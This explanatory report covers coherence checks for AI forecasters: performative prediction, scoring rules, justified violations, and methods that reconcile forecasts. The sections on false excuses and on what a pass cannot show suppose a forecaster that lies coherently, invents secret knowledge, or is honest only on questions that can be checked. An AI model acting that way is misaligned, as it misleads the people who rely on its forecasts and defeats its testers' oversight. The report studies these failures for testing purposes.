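The philosopher Frank Ramsey described the idea of a void conditional in a passage published in 1931 and quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Logic of Conditionals*. He wrote that when the condition p turns out false, "these degrees of belief are rendered void". He added that for someone already certain that p is false, the question is meaningful only as one about what follows from certain laws or hypotheses. This suggests that an unlikely condition may push a forecaster toward the causal reading.

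An unlikely condition also weakens the check, as in the earlier example of a war and the oil price, and can make it useless. Suppose a forecaster gives P a probability of p, and sensibly gives "P and Q" no more than that. The product of P and the conditional answer can't exceed p either. The check therefore compares two numbers between 0 and p, and its score is highest when one of them is 0 and the other is p:

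V = −log(1 − p).

If p is below about 0.01, this maximum is below the threshold of 0.01. The forecaster could then give any probability from 0 to 1 for the conditional question and still pass.

The check can also miss a causal reading when the condition is less extreme. If the rate cut had a probability of 0.05 instead of 0.4, and the conditional and causal answers were still 0.5 and 0.2, the causal answer would score only 0.003. The check flags the difference only if the cut has a probability of at least about 0.14. A pass on an unlikely condition therefore doesn't show whether the forecaster answered the conditional question or the causal one, or whether it answered either well.

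Markets also provide little help when the condition is unlikely. In an example from the Manifold article, a trader thinks a conditional market priced at 50% should be at 80%. If the condition has an even chance of being met, the trader's expected profit is 0.15 on a stake of 0.50, or 30%. If the chance is 10%, the expected profit falls to 6%, less than two years' interest from a savings account that pays 4% a year. Traders may therefore leave an obviously wrong price uncorrected.

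A reader of Dynomight's essay gave an example in which the price for a rarely chosen option is far from that option's usual effect. Amputating a leg might be the best treatment for a cancer patient only if scans show a result that occurs 1% of the time. Doctors would amputate only after seeing that result, so a ticket on recovery given amputation should have a high price. Someone who took that price as the effect of amputating any patient's leg would make a terrible decision.

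### Forecasts that make themselves true

Publishing a forecast can change the outcome it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that thinks a borrower is likely to default and charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. To make a performative forecast like this accurate, the forecaster has to consider how likely the event would be after announcing each possible probability.

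Let f(p) be the probability of the event if the forecaster announces p. The announcement is accurate if

f(p) = p,

which makes p a fixed point. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, traces the problem back to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because public predictions can defeat themselves. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, used mathematical theorems to show that accurate forecasts can exist anyway. With a single probability, it is easy to see why. The resulting probability is at least 0 when the forecaster announces 0, and at most 1 when it announces 1. If f has no jumps, it must equal the announcement somewhere in between.

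There may be more than one such number. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Depositors read the forecast before deciding whether to withdraw their money, and

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The fixed points are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, and 0.6 is unstable. Announcing 0.7 would produce a probability of 0.718, and a forecaster that kept revising its forecast to match the resulting probability would end up at 0.9. If it started at 0.5, which would produce 0.476, it would end up at 0.1.

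Suppose a run would ruin the bank, and a tester asks two copies of the AI one question each. Each copy starts from a guess of 0.3 and corrects it until the number would be accurate if published. The copy asked "Will the bank fail?" moves down from 0.3 to 0.1. The copy asked "Will the bank survive?" starts from a 0.3 chance of survival, or a 0.7 chance of failure. It moves up to a 0.9 chance of failure, so it answers 0.1. Each answer would be correct if the newspaper published it, but the two add up to only 0.2 instead of 1. The arbitrage metric is 1.02, about a hundred times its threshold.

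### Scoring forecasts that change the outcome

The Brier score normally rewards a forecaster for reporting its true belief, but it can reward a false report when the forecast affects its own outcome. The table shows the expected Brier score for four announcements in Oesterheld and colleagues' bank example.

| Announced probability of a run | Resulting probability | Expected Brier score (lower is better) |
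|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.090 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.240 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.090 |
| 1 | 0.946 | 0.054 |

A forecaster that only maximized its score would announce that a run was certain. That forecast would be inaccurate, and it would also do the most to cause the run. Another worry is that, in the first and third rows, the score does not reward the forecaster for calm over panic.

This problem is general. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, the forecast with the best expected score is almost never a fixed point strictly between 0 and 1. In 948 randomly generated cases with five possible outcomes, the average Euclidean distance between the best-scoring forecast and the resulting probabilities was 0.10.

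For yes-or-no questions, a scoring rule can be designed to bring the best announcement arbitrarily close to a fixed point, if there is a known limit on how strongly the forecast affects the event. But such a rule must reward accuracy far more at some probabilities than at others. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near 2/3 and a few cents near 1/2. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee arbitrarily small errors.

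Another approach is to train the forecaster to match outcomes without rewarding it for changing them. The trainer collects the outcomes that followed the last forecast, treats them as fixed, fits the next forecast to them and repeats. Perdomo and colleagues call the end point of this process performatively stable, and for a single probability it is a fixed point. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that a broad class of learning methods converges to stability, namely those whose average loss eventually gets close to that of the best single model in hindsight.

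This removes the incentive to announce that a run is certain, but the forecast a model learns can depend on its initial forecast. In the bank example, a forecaster that initially gave a run a probability of 0.5 would learn to predict calm, and one that started at 0.7 would learn to predict a run. Both would be accurate, but they would fail a negation check if a tester combined one forecaster's probability of a run with the other's probability of no run.

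Being accurate about one's own influence is also a weak standard. Perdomo shows that learning algorithms can always find forecasts that match the outcome frequencies those forecasts help produce, even when a tiny change in the forecast causes a jump in the outcome. But these forecasts can be almost worthless. Suppose each event occurs with exactly the probability a forecaster announces. Announcing 0.5 for every event would be perfectly calibrated but have a Brier score of 0.25, while announcing 0 or 1 each time would score a perfect 0.

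### When influence can excuse a violation

The bank example justifies a sum of 0.2 only if the forecaster has good reason to expect the public to read and believe its answer. If a tester collects both answers privately, depositors never see them, so the bank has a single probability of failure and at least one answer is wrong. Researchers who put thousands of questions to a model and store the replies are also collecting answers privately, so a forecast's influence on events justifies practically none of the violations in published tests.

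A chatbot's private answers could have the same effect as a published forecast if enough depositors asked it about the same bank. Publishing both answers would not make both right. If depositors believed the first and stayed calm, the bank would fail with probability 0.1 and survive with probability 0.9, not the published 0.1. The excuse therefore applies only when the forecaster gives the answers as alternatives, each assuming that it will be the one announced.

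The public must also react strongly to the forecast. Two different answers can both be fixed points only if, over some range, raising the forecast by one percentage point raises the true probability by at least one point. In the bank example, the largest such increase is about 1.25 points. If the forecast had 20% less influence on depositors, and the rest of their behavior depended on things the forecast didn't affect, the increase would always be less than one point. Only one fixed point would then remain, and the forecaster could not justify giving two different answers.

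Self-defeating forecasts don't justify giving two different probabilities for the same event, as long as a higher announced probability always makes the event less likely. For example, if forecasting an epidemic leads people to take precautions, the true probability falls as the announced one rises, so the two can be equal at only one value.

The tester's reaction can also affect the outcome. Fluri and colleagues point out that people won't follow a model's recommendation if a check finds that it conflicts with the model's other answers. A forecaster that expected people to follow its advice may then have predicted the consequences of a decision that nobody will make.

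## How to tell a justified violation from a mistake

When a check flags a set of forecasts, the tester has to decide whether the forecaster made a mistake or has a good excuse. An excuse can also be true but too small to explain the whole discrepancy. The following procedure is a synthesis of ideas from several studies:

1. List every way the questions can settle, working from their full resolution criteria.
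2. Add any missing outcomes to the check and score the same forecasts again.
3. Ask the forecaster directly for the probability that the excuse depends on.
4. Fix the evidence and ask the original questions again, both separately and together.
5. Get the forecaster's explanation before revealing the discrepancy, then test the explanation on new questions.
6. Compare the probability in the excuse with how often such things have happened.

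Nobody appears to have tested the procedure as a whole. Researchers have used language models to look for badly matched questions, which is part of step 1, and have compared separate with joint questions, which is part of step 4. Steps 2 and 3 only apply the rules of probability. Steps 5 and 6 are untested proposals, although experiments on whether models act on their stated beliefs are relevant to step 5.

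### What the excuse has to explain

For the bill whose sponsor may withdraw it, a forecaster gives 0.55 to "Will the bill pass?" and 0.35 to "Will the bill be voted down?", and the check requires the answers to sum to 1. The tester can find missing outcomes by going through the combinations of answers that the check rules out. One such combination is that both questions resolve no, which would happen if the sponsor withdrew the bill or the legislative session ended before a vote. Suppose the legislature guarantees a vote unless the sponsor withdraws the bill, so that withdrawal is the only missing outcome.

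Once withdrawal is counted as a third outcome, the check requires only that the two forecasts sum to no more than 1. The forecaster now passes, but so would one who answered 0.20 and 0.10. The original answers are right only if the probability of withdrawal is exactly 0.10, so the tester needs to ask the forecaster for that probability too.

The tester should ask for the third probability in a new session, without mentioning the earlier forecasts of 0.55 and 0.35. A forecaster that can see them could subtract them from 1 and answer 0.10, whatever it would otherwise have said. If it answers 0.10 without seeing them, the three forecasts sum to 1 and are coherent. If it answers 0.03, they sum to 0.93, which leaves 0.07 unexplained.

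Other excuses make different predictions:

| Excuse | What to ask | What should happen if the excuse is right |
|---|---|---|
| The questions leave out an outcome | The probability of that outcome | It equals the shortfall |
| The questions have different rules | The probability that the difference affects how they settle | It is at least as large as the discrepancy |
| The answers rest on different news | Both questions, with the same articles each time | The discrepancy disappears |
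| The forecaster read a conditional question causally | Both readings, spelled out | The answer to the conditional reading passes the check |
| The forecast affects the event | Both questions, with an assurance that nobody will act on the answers | The discrepancy disappears |

In the rate-cut example, if the forecaster's only problem was that it read the conditional question as a causal one, it should answer 0.5 to the conditional question and 0.2 to the causal one once the tester makes the difference explicit. If it answers 0.2 to both, the causal reading doesn't justify the violation.

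### Asking again with the same evidence

The tester next turns off the forecaster's search tool, supplies a fixed set of articles and repeats the questions in separate sessions, keeping the forecast date and instructions the same. If the discrepancy disappears over several repetitions, different evidence was probably the cause. The answers about the bill should still sum to about 0.90, because withdrawal is possible whichever articles the forecaster reads.

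Then the tester puts both questions in one prompt. Andrews and Sarkar found that asking related questions together almost eliminated one model's incoherence. A discrepancy that appears only in separate sessions therefore suggests that the forecaster can apply the rule but doesn't take the related question into account unless prompted.

Joint questions can also hide a justified violation. When a prompt lists "pass" and "voted down" together, a model may make the two probabilities sum to 1 and answer 0.61 and 0.39. Those answers would satisfy the original check but give withdrawal a probability of zero. Andrews and Sarkar avoided this problem because their ranges covered every possible return. With real events, the tester should include the missing outcome in the joint prompt.

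### Getting the explanation first

Once a forecaster has been shown a discrepancy, it can produce an excuse to fit it, so the tester should record its reasoning first. Yuan and colleagues asked their GPT-5.1 forecaster to give with each probability its reasoning, one to five factors on each side and one to five key uncertainties. Withdrawal would be a more credible excuse if the forecaster had listed it as an uncertainty before anyone noticed the discrepancy. Its absence from the list would count only slightly against the excuse, since a short list could easily omit a 10% risk.

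Pointing out a discrepancy may also make a forecaster abandon a correct answer. In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) tested seven older models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on questions about code, science, math and general facts. After each answer they challenged the model, for example by telling it "Your answer to the initial question is incorrect." The models sometimes gave up answers they were highly confident in and defended answers they had little confidence in.

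Even an explanation given in advance may not describe what drives the forecasts. In another experiment, Pal and colleagues asked the models for probabilities on Metaculus questions, then showed each model a market probability and told it to bet up to $100 in line with its beliefs. At most 79% of any model's bets were on the side that its stated probability favored, and the GPT models often bet on the wrong side more than half the time.

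Most of the models had bet correctly on a coin toss, so they could do the basic task. A model might reasonably have moved its belief toward the market's probability after seeing it, but that alone wouldn't have made the opposite bet attractive. Better-calibrated models were not much more likely to act on their stated confidence; the average correlation across all the experiments was only 0.17. Newer models may do better, but a good forecasting record is still a weak reason to believe what a model says about itself.

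The tester can check the account by choosing new questions on which it predicts different answers. For the withdrawal excuse, these could be questions about other bills:

| Bill | Forecaster's probability of withdrawal | Predicted sum of "pass" and "voted down" |
|---|---|---|
| The sponsor can no longer withdraw it | 0 | 1 |
| The original bill | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| The sponsor has threatened to withdraw it | 0.40 | 0.60 |

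If the answers sum to about 0.90 for every kind of bill, withdrawal is not the reason for the gap. The tester should use several bills of each kind, because a single sum could match the prediction by chance.

### Comparing the excuse with the record

Suppose the forecaster gives withdrawal a probability of 0.10, but the legislature's records show that sponsors withdrew only 3% of similar bills. If 3% is right for this bill, the other two probabilities should sum to 0.97. They sum to 0.90, so withdrawal explains 0.03 of the 0.10 gap and leaves 0.07 unexplained.

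| Probability of withdrawal | Required sum | Unexplained gap | Linear program's adjustment per forecast | Arbitrage metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.0105 |
| 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.07 | 0.035 | 0.0051 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If there is no chance of withdrawal, the linear program raises each forecast by 0.05, to 0.60 and 0.40. If there is a 3% chance, it raises each by 0.035, to 0.585 and 0.385.

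The adjustment still equals a trader's guaranteed profit if the trader can also buy withdrawal tickets elsewhere for 3 cents. Half a ticket each on "pass" and "voted down" costs 45 cents together, and half a ticket on withdrawal costs 1.5 cents. Exactly one of the three half-tickets pays 50 cents, so the trader makes 3.5 cents. The 3% chance of withdrawal has to stay fixed. If the program could change it too, it would move each of the three numbers by only 0.023, but that would include raising the chance of withdrawal above its recorded frequency.

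The arbitrage metric falls to about half its 0.01 threshold, so the program would no longer flag the forecasts. The remaining 0.07 may still be a mistake. The threshold is an allowance for noise, and the tester can measure the forecaster's actual noise instead.

Whether the 0.07 gap is a sign of inaccuracy or incoherence depends on the forecaster's own probability of withdrawal. If that probability is 0.10, the forecasts of 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10 are coherent, but a 3% withdrawal rate would be evidence that they are inaccurate. If it is 0.03, the three forecasts sum to 0.93 and are incoherent.

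### When the forecaster may know better than the record

The 3% is an average over many bills, and the forecaster may know something about this one. Suppose the sponsor has just cancelled a press conference, and sponsors do this before 36% of withdrawals but for only 10% of other bills. The probability of withdrawal should then rise to

(0.03 × 0.36) / (0.03 × 0.36 + 0.97 × 0.10) = 0.10.

So fairly modest evidence can justify the forecaster's number. The tester should ask what the evidence is and whether it would be about 3.6 times as likely to appear if a withdrawal were coming as if one were not.

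The record may also include too few bills to show that the forecaster is wrong. If 3% means 3 bills out of 100, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.6% to 8.5%, which excludes 10%. If it means 1 bill out of 33, the interval extends to about 16%. The tester also has to decide which bills are similar, because a rate based mostly on routine bills may be a poor guide to a controversial one.

A forecaster with special information should give different probabilities for different bills. In the press conference example, it should put the chance of withdrawal at about 10% when the sponsor has cancelled a press conference and about 2% otherwise, for an average of 3% across all bills. If it gives 10% for every bill, it can't be relying on facts about a particular bill. It would have to argue that withdrawals in general have become more common, for instance because a new rule makes them easier.

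### Repeating the questions to measure noise

If the forecaster has no special information and also gives withdrawal a 3% chance, its answers to the other two questions are too low by a total of 7 percentage points. Random variation is the easiest explanation to test.

The tester asks the same questions again in new sessions and ignores the original answers, since the tester noticed them only because they conflicted. Suppose each answer varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.03. The sum of two answers then has a standard deviation of about 0.042, so it would be off by at least 0.07 by chance about one time in ten. The average sum over 20 runs has a standard deviation of only 0.0095. If that average is still 0.90 instead of 0.97, chance is not a plausible explanation.

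Forecasters differ greatly in how much their forecasts vary, so the fixed noise allowance in Paleka and colleagues' frequentist metric can't replace this test.

Noise can also matter more for some questions than for others. When Yuan and colleagues averaged ten runs of their GPT-5.1 forecaster, the average squared gap fell by 76% for negations but only 21% for sets of three or more rival outcomes. If the runs were independent, averaging ten should remove nine-tenths of the squared error caused by noise and none of the error that every run shares. On that assumption, noise caused about 85% of the squared gap for negations and 24% for rival outcomes. The gap that would remain after averaging any number of runs was typically about 8 percentage points for negations and 41 for rival outcomes.

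This "noise" probably includes random variation in the search results as well as in the model's reasoning, because each run could find different articles. Repeating the questions with the same articles each time would separate the two.

### Connections that a forecaster may not notice

A persistent gap may also come from limited reasoning. In *Slightly more realistic personal probability*, first published in 1967, Hacking (2012) considers a person who has to bet on a remote digit of π. To follow the theory of probability fully, the person would have to compute the digit, even if that cost more than the prize.

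In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) explain why the theory is so demanding. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Because this is a mathematical truth, it follows from any other statement, including 1 + 1 = 2. By the consequence rule, a perfectly coherent forecaster must be at least as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. According to the paper, Hacking was among those who proposed relaxing this rule until the reasoner has proved the connection. Garrabrant and colleagues object that this doesn't determine what probabilities the reasoner should give before then.

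The standard called logical induction treats each mathematical statement as a share that pays $1 if the statement is true. The reasoner's probabilities are the share prices, which it revises every day as it slowly receives proofs of more statements. The reasoner meets the standard if no trading strategy that runs in polynomial time can earn unlimited profits from these prices while risking only a limited amount. Polynomial time means that each day's computation takes no longer than some fixed power of the number of days so far.

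A reasoner that meets the standard learns to respect patterns that an efficient program could exploit, often long before it can prove the statements involved. For example, if it has no efficient way to predict the distant digits of π, it will eventually give a probability of about 10% to the claim that any particular one is a 7. Its probabilities become fully coherent only as the number of days goes to infinity.

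Garrabrant and colleagues constructed an algorithm that meets this standard, but they call it impractical. The standard also can't be used to test a real forecaster, because it restricts only long-run behavior. A reasoner could give absurd answers on any finite number of days and still meet it.

A tester can usefully ask whether a simple strategy could exploit the same mistake repeatedly. Suppose every new bill must pass, be voted down or be withdrawn, but the forecaster's probabilities for these outcomes always add up to 0.93. If tickets that pay 1 when their outcome happens are sold at prices equal to those probabilities, a simple program could buy all three and make 0.07 per bill. A mistake that can be exploited this way is harder to excuse than a single failure to notice an obscure connection.

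To find out whether the forecaster missed the connection, the tester can state it in the prompt ("The bill must pass, be voted down or be withdrawn") without mentioning any discrepancy. If the average gap then disappears, the forecaster can probably apply the rule once it knows the possible outcomes. Missing the connection might be tolerable if it were hard to find, such as one that depended on a long calculation from the remaining matches in a sports league, but the three ways a bill can end are much easier to list.

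### False alarms and false excuses

A tester may wrongly penalize a forecaster for including an outcome the tester missed. If developers used the original check in training, the forecaster in the bill example would learn to answer 0.60 and 0.40, and users would lose the warning that the sponsor might withdraw. A tester may also accept a false justification, which leaves a real error in place and may encourage the forecaster to produce more false justifications.

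Strict checks avoid false alarms but miss many errors. Fluri and colleagues prefer strict checks, but expect that testers may have to relax them as models improve and mistakes become rarer. People or trustworthy models would then have to review the violations that the checks flag.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 sets of forecasts contain errors. A strict check might find 10 of the errors and raise no false alarms, while a broader one finds 40 but also flags 60 justified violations. The broader check is more useful if someone carefully reviews the sets it flags. But if developers automatically penalize all of them, 60% of the penalties will be for justified violations.

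Review is even more important when researchers search deliberately for violations. On a check that rotates or mirrors chess boards, Fluri and colleagues' search algorithm found up to nine times as many large errors as random sampling. Those errors were real because the rules of chess are precise. A similar search through forecasting questions would also find model errors, but it would favor questions with missing outcomes or contradictory rules, since these produce large violations even when the forecaster is right.

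How sure the tester should be before accepting an excuse depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. If accepting a false excuse would do ten times as much harm as rejecting a true one, the tester should accept an excuse only if it is at least 91% likely to be true. The tester can also leave a case unresolved and tell users about the discrepancy without penalizing the forecaster.

A mistaken or deceptive forecaster could try to excuse any low sum by claiming to know about an outcome that it can't reveal. The tester can check this claim without knowing the secret by asking, "Will anything other than a vote settle this bill?" Suppose the forecaster answers 0.10 for each of 100 unrelated bills. If its probabilities are right, about ten of the bills should end without a vote, and the chance that three or fewer do is 0.8%.

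This method needs questions that resolve reasonably soon. For forecasts about 2100, the tester would have to judge the forecaster by how it justifies violations on similar short-term questions. A forecaster that expected this could be honest on the short-term questions and still mislead people about the distant future.

### What a pass cannot show

A forecast can pass a coherence check and still be inaccurate. In an extreme example from Andrews and Sarkar, a forecaster that is certain every stock will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent.

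Passing a coherence check also doesn't show that the forecaster is honest. Fluri and colleagues suggest that consistency tests could help catch lies, assuming that it is easier to be consistent when telling the truth. That assumption is plausible if a liar has to invent answers to many related questions in separate sessions, but less so if the forecaster can apply the same distortion every time.

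Suppose the forecaster believes that the bill has a 0.55 chance of passing, a 0.35 chance of being voted down and a 0.10 chance of being withdrawn, but is trying to make passage look more likely. It could double the weight of every future in which the bill passes, rescale the probabilities to sum to 1, and report 0.71, 0.23 and 0.06. If it used the same distorted distribution for every related question, its answers would satisfy any coherence check, and the tester would need outcomes or independent evidence about the bill to discover the lie.

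## What happens when forecasts are made to agree

A developer who finds incoherent forecasts can adjust the numbers until they obey the rule, or train the model to give coherent answers. A theorem gives some reason to expect better accuracy from this, but it applies only if the rule holds for the questions, and it guarantees only that the total score will improve, so some individual forecasts may not.

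### Why some coherent set always scores better

De Finetti showed that for any incoherent set of forecasts, some coherent set has a better Brier score whatever happens. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) proves the same for every continuous proper scoring rule. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score only by reporting what they believe. The Brier score is proper, but the absolute difference between forecast and outcome is not, because someone who believes 0.60 can lower the expected difference from 0.48 to 0.47 by reporting 0.65 instead.

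The theorem has two parts:

- If a set of forecasts is incoherent, some coherent set scores better in every possible outcome.
- If a set of forecasts is coherent, no other set scores at least as well in every possible outcome.

In *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules*, Pruss (2021) replaced the continuity requirement with a weaker condition and proved that this condition can't be weakened further.

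The result for the Brier score has a geometric explanation. Suppose a forecaster gives 0.70 to an event and 0.50 to its negation. These forecasts are the point (0.70, 0.50) in a square, with the forecast for the event on the horizontal axis and the forecast for the negation on the vertical axis. The true outcome is the corner (1, 0) if the event happens and the corner (0, 1) if it doesn't. Coherent forecasts lie on the diagonal between these corners, where the two numbers add up to 1. The Brier score is half the squared distance from the forecaster's point to the corner for the true outcome.

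The nearest point on the diagonal is (0.60, 0.40). The move from (0.70, 0.50) meets the diagonal at a right angle, so by Pythagoras' theorem the squared distance to each end of the diagonal falls by the squared length of the move, 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. The Brier score is half the squared distance, so it improves by 0.01, from 0.17 to 0.16 if the event happens and from 0.37 to 0.36 if it doesn't.

With more questions, the square becomes a cube with more dimensions, and the coherent forecasts fill the solid shape whose corners are the possible outcomes. If f is a point outside the shape, g is the nearest point in it and v is any of its corners, then

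|v − g|² ≤ |v − f|² − |g − f|².

Moving the forecasts to g is called projection, and it therefore brings them closer to every possible outcome. For other proper scores, Predd and colleagues replace squared distance with a Bregman divergence, a related measure that satisfies the same inequality.

Which coherent forecasts are nearest depends on the score. If a forecaster gives an event a probability of 0.89 and its negation 0.01, the projection for the Brier score gives 0.94 and 0.06. The arbitrage metric uses logarithms, and its trader would move the prices to about 0.966 and 0.034. This second pair doesn't guarantee a better Brier score. If the event didn't happen, the score would worsen from 0.886 to 0.933.

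### The cost of a false rule

The theorem defines coherence relative to a list of possible outcomes. If the list is wrong, its guarantee no longer holds. For the bill that its sponsor may withdraw, the correct forecasts are 0.55 for "pass" and 0.35 for "voted down". A developer who believes these must add up to 1 would change them to 0.60 and 0.40.

| Outcome | Probability | Brier score before | Brier score after |
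|---|---|---|---|
| The bill passes | 0.55 | 0.1625 | 0.1600 |
| The legislature votes it down | 0.35 | 0.3625 | 0.3600 |
| The sponsor withdraws it | 0.10 | 0.2125 | 0.2600 |
| Expected score | | 0.2375 | 0.2400 |

The move helps slightly if there is a vote and does much more harm if there isn't. On average, it raises the expected score of each question by 0.0025, the square of the 0.05 change. In the drawing, withdrawal adds a third corner at (0, 0), so the coherent forecasts fill a triangle, and the original point lies inside it.

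If the rule had been true, the same adjustment would have improved the score by exactly 0.0025. For gaps of this size, forcing pairs to add up to 1 therefore improves the average score only if more than half of the gaps are real errors rather than justified. That may well be true for a weak forecaster. For the strong forecaster in the earlier example, mismatched questions caused about two-thirds of the flags, so the adjustment could make its forecasts worse.

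One way to limit the damage is to correct only totals above 1, which a missing outcome can't explain. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (Wang and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) does this for factual questions. The method collects a model's confidence in its own answer and, separately, in several rival answers, then divides its confidence in the original answer by the total. If a model gives 60% to a person being born in 1980 and 60% to 1990, each becomes 50%. If the total is below 1, the method leaves the confidence unchanged, because the list may not include the answer the model would rate most likely. It also gives less weight to rivals that overlap with each other or don't contradict the original answer.

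They combined this correction with a measure of how often the model repeats an answer when asked again. On trivia questions, the gap between confidence and accuracy was on average 0.099 smaller than with the next-best method. The division would leave the bill's 0.55 and 0.35 unchanged, as well as the totals of a model that gives low numbers to everything.

### Which forecast should move?

Even when a coherence rule is true, a violation doesn't show which forecast is wrong. Yuan and colleagues give the example of a forecaster that gives a candidate a 0.40 chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 0.50 chance of winning by at least 5%. Winning by the larger margin can't be more likely. Projection moves both forecasts to 0.45.

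If the true probabilities are 0.50 for the 1% margin and 0.40 for the 5% margin, projection improves both forecasts. If they are 0.40 and 0.30, the original forecast for the 1% margin was exactly right and projection makes it worse. The theorem still holds, because the expected squared error falls by 0.0175 for the 5% margin and rises by only 0.0025 for the 1% margin. But a user who asked only about the 1% margin gets a less accurate forecast.

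The same thing shows up in their real data. Their GPT-5.1 forecaster had a Brier score of 0.152 on the original questions and 0.176 on the negations that another model had written, although each negation concerns the same event as its original. Suppose a developer had made each pair agree by averaging the original forecast with the one implied by the negation. The squared error of an average of two forecasts is the average of their squared errors minus a quarter of the squared gap between them. From the published figures, the new score would be

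(0.1517 + 0.1765) / 2 − 0.0468 / 4 = 0.1524.

Across both halves of each pair, this is a clear improvement, from 0.1641 to 0.1524, but on the original questions alone it is very slightly worse than leaving the forecasts unchanged. Averaging would have given the less accurate answers too much influence.

### Adjusting forecasts by arbitrage

Paleka and colleagues built ArbitrageForecaster, which corrects forecasts using the trader from their arbitrage metric. For each question, it writes the related questions that one of the checks needs, asks a base model to forecast them all, and calculates the coherent prices the trader would set. It then reports the trader's price for the original question.

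The result isn't automatically coherent, because the system builds a new set of related questions each time. Suppose the base model gives 0.5 to a question, 0.6 to a paraphrase and 0.7 to a paraphrase of the paraphrase. The system answers the original question with about 0.55, by combining the first two forecasts, and the paraphrase with about 0.65, by combining the last two. Paleka and colleagues therefore applied the system to its own output, up to four times. They proved that if each repetition uses the same related questions and the forecasts settle on probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, the violations of that check shrink to zero.

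The table shows average arbitrage violations on questions from news articles, with GPT-4o-mini as the base model. Each of the last three columns gives the result after four rounds of correction with a single check.

| | Base model | Negation | Paraphrase | Expected evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation violations | 0.036 | 0.004 | 0.024 | 0.025 |
| Paraphrase violations | 0.013 | 0.005 | 0.002 | 0.005 |
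| "And" violations | 0.006 | 0.035 | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| Conditional violations | 0.062 | 0.131 | 0.071 | 0.040 |
| Average of all ten checks | 0.030 | 0.046 | 0.026 | 0.017 |
| Brier score | 0.185 | 0.201 | 0.175 | 0.173 |

Correcting for negation nearly eliminated negation violations, but it doubled conditional violations, raised "and" violations almost sixfold and made the forecasts less accurate. A developer who checked only negation would have judged the system a success.

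The expected-evidence version did better on every line of the table. Each round added a new question that might bear on the original, which may have brought in a factor missing from the model's earlier forecast, whereas a negation only rewords the original question. But nearly all the gain in accuracy came in the first round, and Paleka and colleagues concluded that ArbitrageForecaster doesn't reliably improve accuracy or results on the checks it isn't built on.

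A similar idea worked in a Metaculus forecasting contest for bots. According to *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025), the winner had its model consider related possibilities alongside each question. For a question about whether a country's first quarter of negative growth would come in the fall, the model also considered summer and winter.

Cost limits how many rounds of the arbitrage approach anyone can run. Applying all ten checks takes 49 model calls per question, and each further round multiplies the number of calls by 49. Paleka and colleagues estimated that four rounds would cost about $2,500 per question even with a cheap model.

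### Letting a model read the reasoning

Projection and arbitrage see only the numbers. Yuan and colleagues argue that the information needed to decide which forecast should move is in the reasoning behind each one. In the election example, one answer may rest on recent polls and the other on the state of the economy, and someone who has read both can form a better view than either answer contains. Their method works as follows:

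1. The researchers group each question with the negation, rival outcomes and nested events that Claude wrote for it. A cluster has about seven questions on average.
2. The GPT-5.1 forecaster answers each question separately, giving a probability and its reasons.
3. A smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, receives all the questions, probabilities and reasons in the cluster and says whether one of the events will happen.
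4. The revised forecast is the likelihood that the smaller model gives to "yes", divided by its combined likelihood for "yes" and "no". The system repeats this for every question in the cluster.

The researchers fine-tuned the smaller model on ForecastBench questions that had already resolved. The training penalty had three parts with almost equal weights: the Brier score, the size of the violations, and the squared distance between the revised forecasts and the original ones. They calculated the Brier score only on the ForecastBench questions, so the generated questions affected training only through the other two parts.

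They then tested the method on 1,587 later questions and compared it with several alternatives. In the table, "sum violations" are violations involving negations and sets of rival outcomes. Negative numbers are improvements on the original GPT-5.1 forecasts.

| Method | Brier score | Sum violations | Nesting violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| Fine-tuned model without the reasoning | −2.7% | −82% | −79% |
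| Fine-tuned model without the violation penalty | −9.7% | −52% | −37% |
| Fine-tuned model given ten runs of one question | −8.9% | −58% | −50% |
| Plain average of ten runs | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Projection | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1 told to reconcile the numbers | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1 given the reasoning, without fine-tuning | −5.8% | −18% | −2% |

Projection and instructing GPT-5.1 to reconcile the numbers both made the forecasts perfectly coherent, but projection made them slightly more accurate, while the instruction made them less accurate. GPT-5.1 had to reassess every probability using the questions, the earlier numbers and the rules, without the reasons or the news behind the earlier forecasts, so it was probably replacing researched answers with less informed ones.

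The fine-tuned model was the only one that did well on both accuracy and coherence, but its gain in accuracy doesn't seem to have come from making forecasts agree. The model was just as accurate without the violation penalty, and about as accurate when it read ten separate runs of the original question and no related questions. Neither difference was statistically significant, nor was the fine-tuned model's lead in accuracy over a plain average of ten runs (p = 0.21).

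Access to the reasoning accounted for most of the improvement in accuracy. The violation penalty made the forecasts much more coherent with little or no loss of accuracy. That is useful to anyone who has to act on several related forecasts at once, but it is a weaker result than showing that coherence makes forecasts more accurate.

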